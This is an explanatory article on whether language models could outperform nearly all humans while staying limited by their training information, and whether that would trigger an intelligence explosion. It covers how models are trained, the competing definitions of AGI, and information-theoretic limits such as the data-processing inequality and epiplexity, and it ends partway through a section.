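# Whether AI can become smarter than nearly all humans while bounded by its training information

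## The claim, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and researchers disagree about how far the approach can go. One position is that a language model could outperform almost every person on cognitive tasks but would still be limited by what it learned in training, so unlimited runaway growth in machine intelligence would not necessarily follow.

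That position contains three propositions. They need separate names, because different evidence bears on each.

- The surpassing claim: a language model can cross the threshold, meaning general cognitive ability above that of nearly all adults (99 percent of them, unless another figure appears) over a broad range of tasks.
- The limit claim: a model's training information, meaning everything that enters it through training, restricts what it can come to know or do.
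- The no-explosion claim: crossing the threshold does not by itself set off an intelligence explosion.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who made the argument in 1965 in a paper published as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and capability accelerates far beyond human level. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), says the argument depends most on the assumption that gains in intelligence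 keep bringing proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

### Why the propositions are independent

Good's argument starts from a machine that is smarter than every human, which is a higher bar than being smarter than nearly all humans. A model could exceed 99 percent of adults in general ability and still be worse at AI research than professional researchers, who are in the top 1 percent at that job. Chalmers notes that even a system well below human level could start an intelligence explosion if it could improve itself.

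The surpassing claim and the limit claim can both be true, because a ceiling can lie above human level. Someone who had mastered every textbook in every field would have learned everything from other people and would know nothing beyond the textbooks, yet hardly anyone could match that person's knowledge across all fields. The ceiling for language models could be below the level of ordinary adults, a little above the best specialists or far higher. Where it lies is an empirical question that the existence of a ceiling doesn't settle.

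Nor does the limit claim establish the no-explosion claim. If the ceiling is high enough, progress could accelerate a long way before reaching it. The reverse inference fails too, because an explosion could fizzle with no shortage of information at all. Chalmers gives the example of diminishing returns in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Multiply those gains together and the series never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point, even though every machine in it is smarter than the last. (Chalmers himself thinks returns are more likely to hold up than this.)

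People do in fact hold many of the possible combinations:

- Roger Dearnaley, in the essay *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, accepts all three propositions, though he makes an exception for fields such as mathematics where a machine can check the answers.
- The journalist Timothy B. Lee comes close to the same view in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*: AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but knowledge is the bottleneck, and he expects performance on many tasks to flatten out around human level.
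- Good accepted that machines would surpass people and inferred the explosion directly from it.
- The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects the limit claim, at least as a lasting obstacle: in *But won’t we run out of data*, a data shortage slows AI companies only until someone invents methods that need less data.
- A 2026 column in Asia Times takes the surpassing to have happened already, sees no explosion, and puts this down to diminishing returns.
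- David Thorstad, a philosopher who grants near-human AI for the sake of argument, rejects the explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) because he finds its growth assumptions unsupported, whatever the state of the training data.
- An article from the University of Sydney denies that today's models exceed human intelligence or improve themselves, which leaves open what later ones could do.

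### Tokens, pre-training and the base model

The meaning of the limit claim depends on what a model is trained on. A few years ago, that was mostly text that people wrote. This is no longer true of many leading models, because training has changed at several stages.

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word or a group of digits. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity Large. Each of these tokens covers an average of 4.84 bytes of English web text, or a little under five characters,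 and the number 1234567 is split into 1, 234 and 567.

Pre-training is the long first stage. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program compares this with the token that really came next, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its behavior) to make the real token more probable in that context. Formally, training lowers the loss

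$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gave it after seeing everything before it. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers. Note that the loss makes no distinction between true and false continuations: if writers commonly make some mistake, the model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake.

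The amount of training text has grown quickly. Lee writes that GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens and DeepMind's Chinchilla, two years later, on 1.4 trillion. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports 45 trillion, including images, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model, and all it does is continue text. Given a question, it might produce an answer, or it might produce four more questions, as in an exam paper. In *It's All Training* (2026), a small base model pre-trained on web pages gave no valid answers until it had further training. A base model may well have the relevant knowledge, but it has no particular tendency to use it to help the reader, or to write like the best of its sources rather than a typical one.

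The information in pre-training originally comes from human authors, but increasingly it passes through another model first. The data for the Trinity models came from the company DatologyAI, which generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. It did this mostly by rephrasing good web pages, for instance by turning an article into questions and answers or by making its tone more suitable for teaching. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a similar effort, motivated by the limited supply of crawlable web text, that produced 486 billion tokens.

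The information in a rephrased page comes from the original page and from whatever the rewriting model learned in its own training. A theorem called the data-processing inequality formalizes this limit. *It's All Training* reports on models pre-trained only on synthetic text generated from seed material such as Wikipedia. When asked about people and things outside the seeds, one of these models declined to answer in 67 percent of cases, against 7 percent for a comparable model trained on the web. The synthetic-text model trained on far fewer tokens and scored very well for factual accuracy, so the rewriting clearly made the material easier to learn from, but it didn't supply facts the seeds had left out.

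### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

All training after pre-training is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as requests paired with good responses. The information comes from whoever wrote the examples, such as paid specialists or a stronger model.

In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own responses, each response receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behavior more probable. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and assigns the rewards. The new information in this form is human judgment. People can often recognize a better answer than they could write, so this training already makes the model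 depend slightly less on human writing.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned judge with an automatic check. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) lists typical ones: whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution, or whether a program passes its tests. In the notation of *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), the aim is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]$$

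The training procedure draws a problem $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, has the model $\pi_\theta$ write an attempt $y$, gets a reward $r$ from the checker, and adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward. By 2026 this had become the dominant way to train models for reasoning, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm, compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the two correct attempts more probable and the steps in the other six less probable. If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from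 that problem.

The model writes almost all of the text in this process. The problem and the verdict come from outside, and nobody has to show the model how to reach the solution. This is the main reason why "trained on human text" no longer describes such systems well. But the verdict provides little information. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it reports success or failure at the end without showing where an attempt went wrong, and Ord stresses that the model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before receiving it.

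The method also needs tasks that a program can check, and much of human work can't be checked that way. One response, described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is to break quality into explicit criteria and have a language model grade each one. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended writing, but the grades reflect what the grading model learned in its own training, so they are a weaker source of anything new than a proof checker or a software test.

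DeepSeek's recent models combine several training methods. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company fine-tuned separate copies of the base model for domains such as mathematics and coding, and applied reinforcement learning to each copy. It then combined the copies through distillation, in which a single student model learns to match the token probabilities of its teachers. The successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, used the same general method and introduced no new post-training algorithm. All the substantive changes were in the data: environments in which the model can act, and automated pipelines that generate tasks. An environment might be a simulated computer where the model runs a command and sees what happens. The computer's responses are also training information, although no human wrote them in advance.

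### Producing an answer

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and the model generates text by repeatedly choosing a next token and adding it to the text so far. The choice is normally partly random, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how random it is. At temperature $T$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1.

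*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) used a temperature of 0.7 to encourage variety in model-written training text. This setting produces more varied text than always choosing the most likely next token, but less varied text than sampling from the model's raw probabilities. Changing the temperature adds no information about the world, but a low setting can improve a model's performance by suppressing the scattered errors it learned from many different writers.

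Many current models also reason at length before they answer, writing out intermediate steps. These steps become part of the text the model uses to generate what comes next, so a hard question can receive far more computation than an easy one. Ord reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and that an update that May used about 23,000. Sirovatka and colleagues give a range of tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens for reasoning models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how some reasoning habits, such as going back to check a step, emerged during reinforcement learning without anyone programming them in.

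Reasoning of this kind works out the consequences of information the model already has. It can produce a proof that nobody had written down, but it can't reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run, unless that result follows from things already known. Models that can search the web, read documents or run programs receive new information while they work. That information stays in the text of the session and doesn't change the model's parameters unless a developer later trains on that text.

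## What it means to be smarter than nearly all humans

To judge whether a model is smarter than nearly all humans, an evaluator must choose which humans to compare it with, which tasks to use, how to combine the results on different tasks, and how much time, which tools and how many attempts to allow. Different choices can lead to opposite answers about the same model.

Whether current AI counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks, depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definitions it considers, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic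 one was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

People often make such claims without saying what standard they are using. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

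### Published definitions

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates systems on performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how many tasks they do that well). The fourth of its five performance levels, originally named "Virtuoso" and now "Exceptional", is "at least 99th percentile of skilled adults". The fifth, "Superhuman", means outperforming every human.

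The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. A footnote gives a different bar, "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050.

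Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described this level of AI in at least three ways. In January 2025, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* about AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". A year later, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) described "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The next month, he told a summit in India that models would surpass "most humans for most things" within a few years, according to The News International's *AI to overtake human brainpower*. This last description is far weaker than the other two because "most" could mean 51 percent.

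| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | On which tasks | On how many of them | With what resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptional AGI (Morris and colleagues) | 99th percentile of adults who have the skill | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | "Most", with no exact share | Use of tools left open |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | Economically useful non-physical tasks | 90 percent, in every occupation | At most 5 times the cost of human labor |
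| 2025 formula (Amodei) | "Almost all humans" | "Things" in general | "Almost all" | Unstated |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | A Nobel Prize winner | Biology, programming, mathematics, engineering, writing and others | Most relevant fields | Everything a person working remotely has, including internet access |

### The reference population

A percentile depends on who is in the comparison. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a model's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes a large difference for specialized work. Suppose that only 2 percent of adults can read a chest X-ray. A model that matched the median person in that group would be at the 99th percentile of all adults, but it would only reach "Competent", the second level on the DeepMind scale. For skills that nearly everyone has, such as following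 a story, a model's percentile among skilled adults is almost the same as its percentile among all adults.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is much higher than "90th percentile" makes it sound. The system has to outperform accountants at accounting, translators at translation, and so on for every such occupation, which probably no human has ever been able to do.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a lower bar, which is to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) cites census figures showing that 37 percent of American adults aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree. Education is only a rough guide to ability, but if those graduates were the most able 37 percent, the typical graduate would be at about the 81st percentile of all adults. A model could match that person and still fall well short of the 99th-percentile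 threshold.

All these comparisons are with individual people. Being smarter than humanity working together is a much higher standard. A model that had just passed the threshold would still have 10 million people above it in every billion adults, and those people can divide up a problem, check each other's work and build on what earlier generations wrote down. The forecasting question *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* explains that the "well-educated adult" definition covers abilities that educated individuals often have and excludes the "superhuman aggregate" of what all of them know.

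The AI in the comparison can also be a single system or many copies. Amodei's powerful AI includes millions of copies, each running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and able to work together, so it can be compared with institutions as well as individuals. How much the copies would add is uncertain. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* argues that a million Einsteins on one project would run into diminishing returns, because much of their time would go to routine work or waiting for experimental results. It also matters whether the systems being counted together are the same model. Around the time of the claims about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a different, more capable internal model generated the proof, so it isn't straightforward evidence about Astra.

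### Tasks and resources

A model can rank far above nearly everyone or below an ordinary employee, depending on which tasks are chosen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Each score is a share of the test, not a percentile among people. Very few adults could solve even one of the mathematics problems, but many can operate a computer competently, so the model's lead over a typical adult must be much larger on the first test than on the second, where it may have no lead at all.

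Complex, open-ended work is a harder test of AI than any set of self-contained questions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the leading AI agents of the time assignments from working professionals to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The agents completed about 1 in 4, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Second Thoughts uses "intermediate superintelligence" to mean AI that modestly exceeds people at complex, open-ended work such as designing better AI.

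Resources also matter, and definitions tend to be vaguest about them. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that requires a model to explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness (the software that connects the model to the test) and 99.9 percent with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. People who consider that stored reasoning part of the model will prefer the higher score, while those who want to compare models from different companies on equal terms will prefer the lower one.

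The number of attempts can have an equally large effect. A model that solves a problem on 30 percent of independent attempts has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten, since $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. This helps if a unit test or proof checker can pick out the correct attempt. If nobody can tell which of the ten is right, the model is still wrong most of the time.

The comparison also depends on which tools the human may use. Morris and colleagues suggest that a fair test of a self-driving car might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, a lawyer could consult a legal database, or even another AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also limits cost and requires the system to be on sale, while Morris and colleagues require only demonstrated capability. A very expensive model kept for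 a company's internal use could therefore meet their definition but not the institute's.

### Combining different abilities

Suppose there are ten cognitive abilities, and ask how many people are in the top 1 percent on all of them. If the abilities correlate perfectly, the same people come top every time, and the answer is 1 in 100. If the abilities are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{10^{20}}$$

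That is one person in a hundred billion billion, or more than ten billion times the number of people alive.

Real abilities lie between these extremes. A simple model of the middle ground makes each score partly shared and partly specific:

$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,G + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_i$$

Here $X_i$ is a person's score on ability $i$, $G$ is a component common to all ten abilities, $E_i$ is a component specific to ability $i$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two abilities. $G$ and every $E_i$ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. With $\rho = 0.5$, an illustrative value, about 1 person in 100,000 is in the top 1 percent on all ten.

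Being in the top 1 percent overall, measured by the average of the ten scores, is far easier than being in the top 1 percent on every score. With the same correlation, a person with even abilities reaches the top 1 percent overall by being at about the 96th percentile on each score. A thousand times as many people reach the 99th percentile overall as reach it on every score. The threshold concerns general ability, so it applies to the average.

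These figures show how rare such people are, but they are little help in judging how hard either bar is for a machine to meet, because an AI isn't drawn from the human population. It might be far above every person on eight abilities and below most children on the other two, a combination that hardly ever occurs in people. Whether such a system counts as smarter than nearly all humans depends almost entirely on the rule for combining abilities, because strengths can make up for weaknesses in an average but not under an "everything" rule.

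Most published definitions fall somewhere in between. Morris and colleagues require a system to reach the given level on most tasks. They expect the right share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, because individual people also do better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that this scheme makes generality all-or-nothing, and propose five grades of generality instead.

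### Whether intelligence has a single dimension

Some critics think that no rule for combining abilities into a single measure can work. Kevin Kelly's *WIRED* essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) asserts that "intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept". Kelly asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. No scientific measure gives such an order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. A calculator likewise excels only at arithmetic. Kelly also argues that every engineering design involves tradeoffs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist.

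The usual reply is that abilities correlate. Since the psychologist Charles Spearman's work in 1904, researchers have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In the model above with $\rho = 0.5$, the common component $G$ accounts for half of the variation in each score, so saying that one person is generally more able than another is quite informative. Amodei reports that AI systems similarly get better at essentially every cognitive skill researchers can measure when they are given more computation and more training tasks.

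This answers Kelly only in part. Correlations among people show that "smarter" is a useful word for comparing people, and the observation by Amodei, who runs an AI company, suggests that it is also useful for comparing successive models. Neither guarantees that a model strong in one ability will be strong in others, as people tend to be. But comparing a model with a person doesn't always require a single scale, because a model that is better on nearly every dimension comes out ahead under any reasonable weighting. The result depends on the weights only when each is better at many things, and in that case Kelly has a point.

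His other arguments are weaker. He predicts that no one entity will do everything that people do better than they do. Evidence could refute this prediction, which would make no sense if the comparison were meaningless. Tradeoffs could make a general model worse at chess than a dedicated program, but it could still beat nearly every human.

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues have since made a related argument, described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. They say that evolution made human intelligence highly specialized, and that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had already said that such arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are extremely general. Whoever is right about the brain, the threshold of being smarter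 than nearly all humans only requires a comparison with humans. The paper's alternative to AGI, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do, relies on the same comparison.

### A model that cannot remember last week

A model could know more medicine, law and history than any living person and still be unable to retain a new fact for a week. *A Definition of AGI* found something close to this when it applied a battery of tests to GPT-4 and GPT-5. Aguilera Briones describes the result as a jagged profile, strong in knowledge-dense areas and critically deficient in long-term memory storage.

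If the forgetful model scores three standard deviations above the human mean on nine abilities and three below on memory, its average is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The top 1 percent starts at about 1.7 in the ten-ability model, so the forgetful model easily passes on a simple average. It clearly fails under the "everything" rule because of its memory score.

The average probably overstates the model's ability, because memory counts as only one of ten abilities, while a large share of jobs depend on remembering things like what a client wanted or what went wrong last month. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, this one deficit could make the model fall short in many occupations. It would also struggle to qualify as Amodei's powerful AI, which carries out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills for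 generality, but they don't say how long a skill has to last, so a model that learns from examples within a session and then loses what it learned is a borderline case.

If the model has tools to save notes to a file and search them later, it can look up a fact from last week, much as a forgetful person uses a diary. That works well for isolated facts, but it seems less likely to work for skills that people build through months of practice and could not fully write down.

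## What it means to be bounded by training information

The claim that AI is bounded by its training information can mean at least three things, which a language model trained on the notes of thousands of doctors can illustrate. The imitation limit is the supposed rule that a model can't do better than the best people whose output it learned from. Under this rule, the model would not diagnose patients better than the best of those doctors. The information limit is that a model can't infer facts about the world that its inputs leave undetermined, such as the result of a blood test that nobody ran. The compute limit restricts what a model can extract from its inputs with finite computation. For example, the notes might together imply that two drugs interact badly, although no doctor has noticed, and the model might lack the computation to work this out.

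Only the information limit follows from a general theorem. A limit on skill is a different claim, though people often cite the theorem to conclude that a model can't become more skilled than its teachers.

### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a quantity $X$ is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

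where $p(x)$ is the probability of each possible value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and the roll of a fair die has $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the average amount by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose someone rolls a die and reports only whether the result was even. Three equally likely results remain, with an entropy of about 1.58 bits, so the report carries 1 bit of information about the roll.

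The data-processing inequality applies to a chain $X \to Y \to Z$, in which $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. Whoever produces $Z$ may use $Y$ and any random numbers unrelated to $X$, but may not look at $X$ again. In every such chain,

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

A translation or summary of the die report, or a discussion of it by a thousand experts, would still contain at most 1 bit of information about the roll.

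For a language model, let $X$ be some fact about the world, $Y$ everything the model receives, including its training information, the prompt, and anything it looks up while it works, and $Z$ its answer. Under the data processing inequality, the answer can't carry more information about the fact than the inputs did. If $Y$ covered only human-written text, the inequality wouldn't apply to a model that also trained on laboratory results, because those results can give the model information about the fact that the text doesn't contain.

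### A coin flip and a 600-digit number

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and nobody sees or records the result. Nothing the model receives depends on how the coin landed, so the mutual information is zero. If the model answers "heads" with probability $q$, its chance of being right is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $q$ is. More thought won't raise this above 50 percent, and neither will more intelligence.

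Partial evidence lets a model do better than guessing but still limits its accuracy. If a witness saw the coin and reports the result correctly 90 percent of the time, the report carries about 0.53 bits of information. A model with only that report can be right at most 90 percent of the time.

A 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes determines those primes, because every whole number has only one prime factorization. Anyone who has the number therefore has all the information about its factors, and the data-processing inequality permits a program to recover them exactly. A very simple program would eventually find them by trying every possible divisor, but there could be about $10^{300}$ to try. A computer that tested a billion billion divisors per second would need around $10^{282}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Much faster methods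 exist, but no publicly known method could factor a well-chosen number of this size on ordinary computers in a practical amount of time. A better algorithm could solve this problem, whereas no algorithm could recover the coin flip.

Between having information and being able to use it there are many intermediate stages. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the example of a list with $n$ positions, all of them 0 except for a single 1. The list fully determines where the 1 is, but a searcher who has time to inspect only $b$ positions learns on average

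$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits about its location. With 1,024 positions and time to inspect half, this comes to 5.5 bits out of 10. Half the time the searcher finds the 1 and gains all 10 bits, and half the time the searcher learns only that it is in the other half, which is worth 1 bit. More time brings the total closer to 10 bits, and nothing can bring it higher.

The same researchers tested this idea on 48 binary sequences, each generated by a short hidden rule. They used only the first 16 bits of each sequence as evidence and searched ever larger sets of possible rules for those that fitted. Predictions of the next 64 bits improved as the search grew. Averaging over all the rules that fitted gave 75 percent accuracy, against 54 percent for a small neural network trained only on the same 16 bits. The comparison somewhat favors the search, because the researchers had included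 the true rule among the candidates, which gave the search information that the network didn't have.

The data-processing inequality therefore limits what a model can know about facts that its training information leaves undetermined, but it does not cap the model's skill. The axioms of mathematics determine which proofs are valid, and the rules of chess determine the best move in any position. The inequality would allow a model to be far better than any human at finding proofs and playing chess.

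### Two arguments from the theorem

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) can be easy to misread on this point. It defines the reliability ceiling of a task as $I(X;Y)/H(Y)$, where $X$ is now the prompt and $Y$ the target output. This is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt removes, and the data-processing inequality implies that no model of any size can exceed it.

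The ceiling is 1 for formal proofs, arithmetic and code with a complete specification, so the theorem doesn't limit a model in those areas. It is below 1 for factual questions and medical diagnosis, but documents or further tests can raise it. For creative writing it stays below 1 whatever the model is told, because there is no single correct output. That doesn't mean a model must write worse than people, since a human novelist couldn't guess another writer's exact words from a one-line prompt either. The calculation also treats the prompt as the model's only source of information, so a bound on the whole model would have to include what the model remembers from training.

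A model's output can't contain information about the world that the model never received. This doesn't rule out improving a model by training it on such synthetic data, because the model may not have extracted everything useful from its inputs, and no finite computation guarantees that it has. In *It's All Training*, some models learned efficiently from rewritten text without gaining any new facts, which fits this distinction between receiving information and extracting what is useful from it.

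### Kolmogorov complexity and AlphaZero

Mutual information describes random quantities on average. Theorists use Kolmogorov complexity to measure the information in one particular object, such as a trained model's parameters. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops. That program is tiny for a million alternating zeros and ones, but for a million recorded coin flips it is almost certainly about as long as the record itself. No program can calculate $K(x)$ for every string, although any compressed copy of a string gives an upper bound.

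The algorithmic counterpart of the data-processing inequality is

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

where $f$ is a program and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. The reason is simple: "run this program on this input" is already a complete description of the output. Leonid Levin proved more general non-growth results in 1974. In plain words, no mechanical procedure, even one that uses random numbers, can be relied on to produce large amounts of information about something when its inputs contained none.

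AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, shows how little this restricts skill. Given the rules of chess and no human games, it played against itself until it was better than any person. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules and the training algorithm are both short, so by the inequality above the trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity too. Yet it holds megabytes of parameters that encode openings, tactics and the relative values of pieces. Finzi and colleagues think that a theory on which AlphaZero learned almost nothing is "clearly missing the mark". Someone with only the rules and the training program would still need thousands of hours on specialized chips to produce the trained network.

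AlphaZero had nobody to imitate, so it doesn't directly test the imitation limit. It does refute the broader idea that superhuman skill must already be present somewhere in the training information, but it doesn't refute the information limit. The results of AlphaZero's games count as training information, but they follow entirely from the rules and the moves, so they added no facts about the outside world. Medicine has no comparably short set of rules from which a computer could derive a new drug's side effects.

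### Epiplexity

Mutual information and Kolmogorov complexity don't account for the work needed to extract information, so they can't measure what AlphaZero gained by playing. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that can, called epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"). It is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

The definition starts from a problem about sending messages. To send a dataset $X$ in as few bits as possible, the sender can first transmit a program that predicts the data and then transmit whatever the program fails to predict. A more elaborate program leaves less to correct but takes more bits to send. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, the best one is

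$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the expected number of bits needed for the data with the program's help. The epiplexity $S_T(X)$ is $|P^*|$, the length of the best program. The rest of the message is the time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$, meaning everything that looks like noise to an observer with that much time.

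A million coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of a million bits and almost no epiplexity, since "each flip is fifty-fifty" is a very short program. Alternating zeros and ones have little of either. A cryptographic random-number generator stretches a short secret key into a million-bit string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. An observer with unlimited time could find the key and reproduce the entire string from a few hundred bits, but for an observer with realistic limits, the string has a time-bounded entropy of a million bits, just as the coin flips do.

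Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Just before the network trains on each item $Z_i$, they record how many bits it needs to encode that item. They subtract the number that the finished network needs, and add up the differences:

$$\sum_{i} \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)} \right)$$

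The estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If a network needs 10, 8, 7 and then 6 bits to encode four successive items, and the finished network would need 6 for each, the estimate is $4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7$ bits. The estimate is near zero for coin flips, because the loss never falls, and low for a simple pattern, because the loss falls almost immediately and then stops.

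Finzi and colleagues say that this estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result may not be a bound on anything, and it doesn't guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. They also use a more rigorous method, in which a student network learns from samples that a teacher network generates, but it is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The quick estimate is usually several times larger, although the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for stating how many bits a model has learned. A later paper, *Compositional Objectives* (2026), notes that neither method gives a step-by-step signal that takes little compute, which a developer would need to train a network directly on this quantity.

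### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to resolve three conflicts between classical information theory and what happens when people train models.

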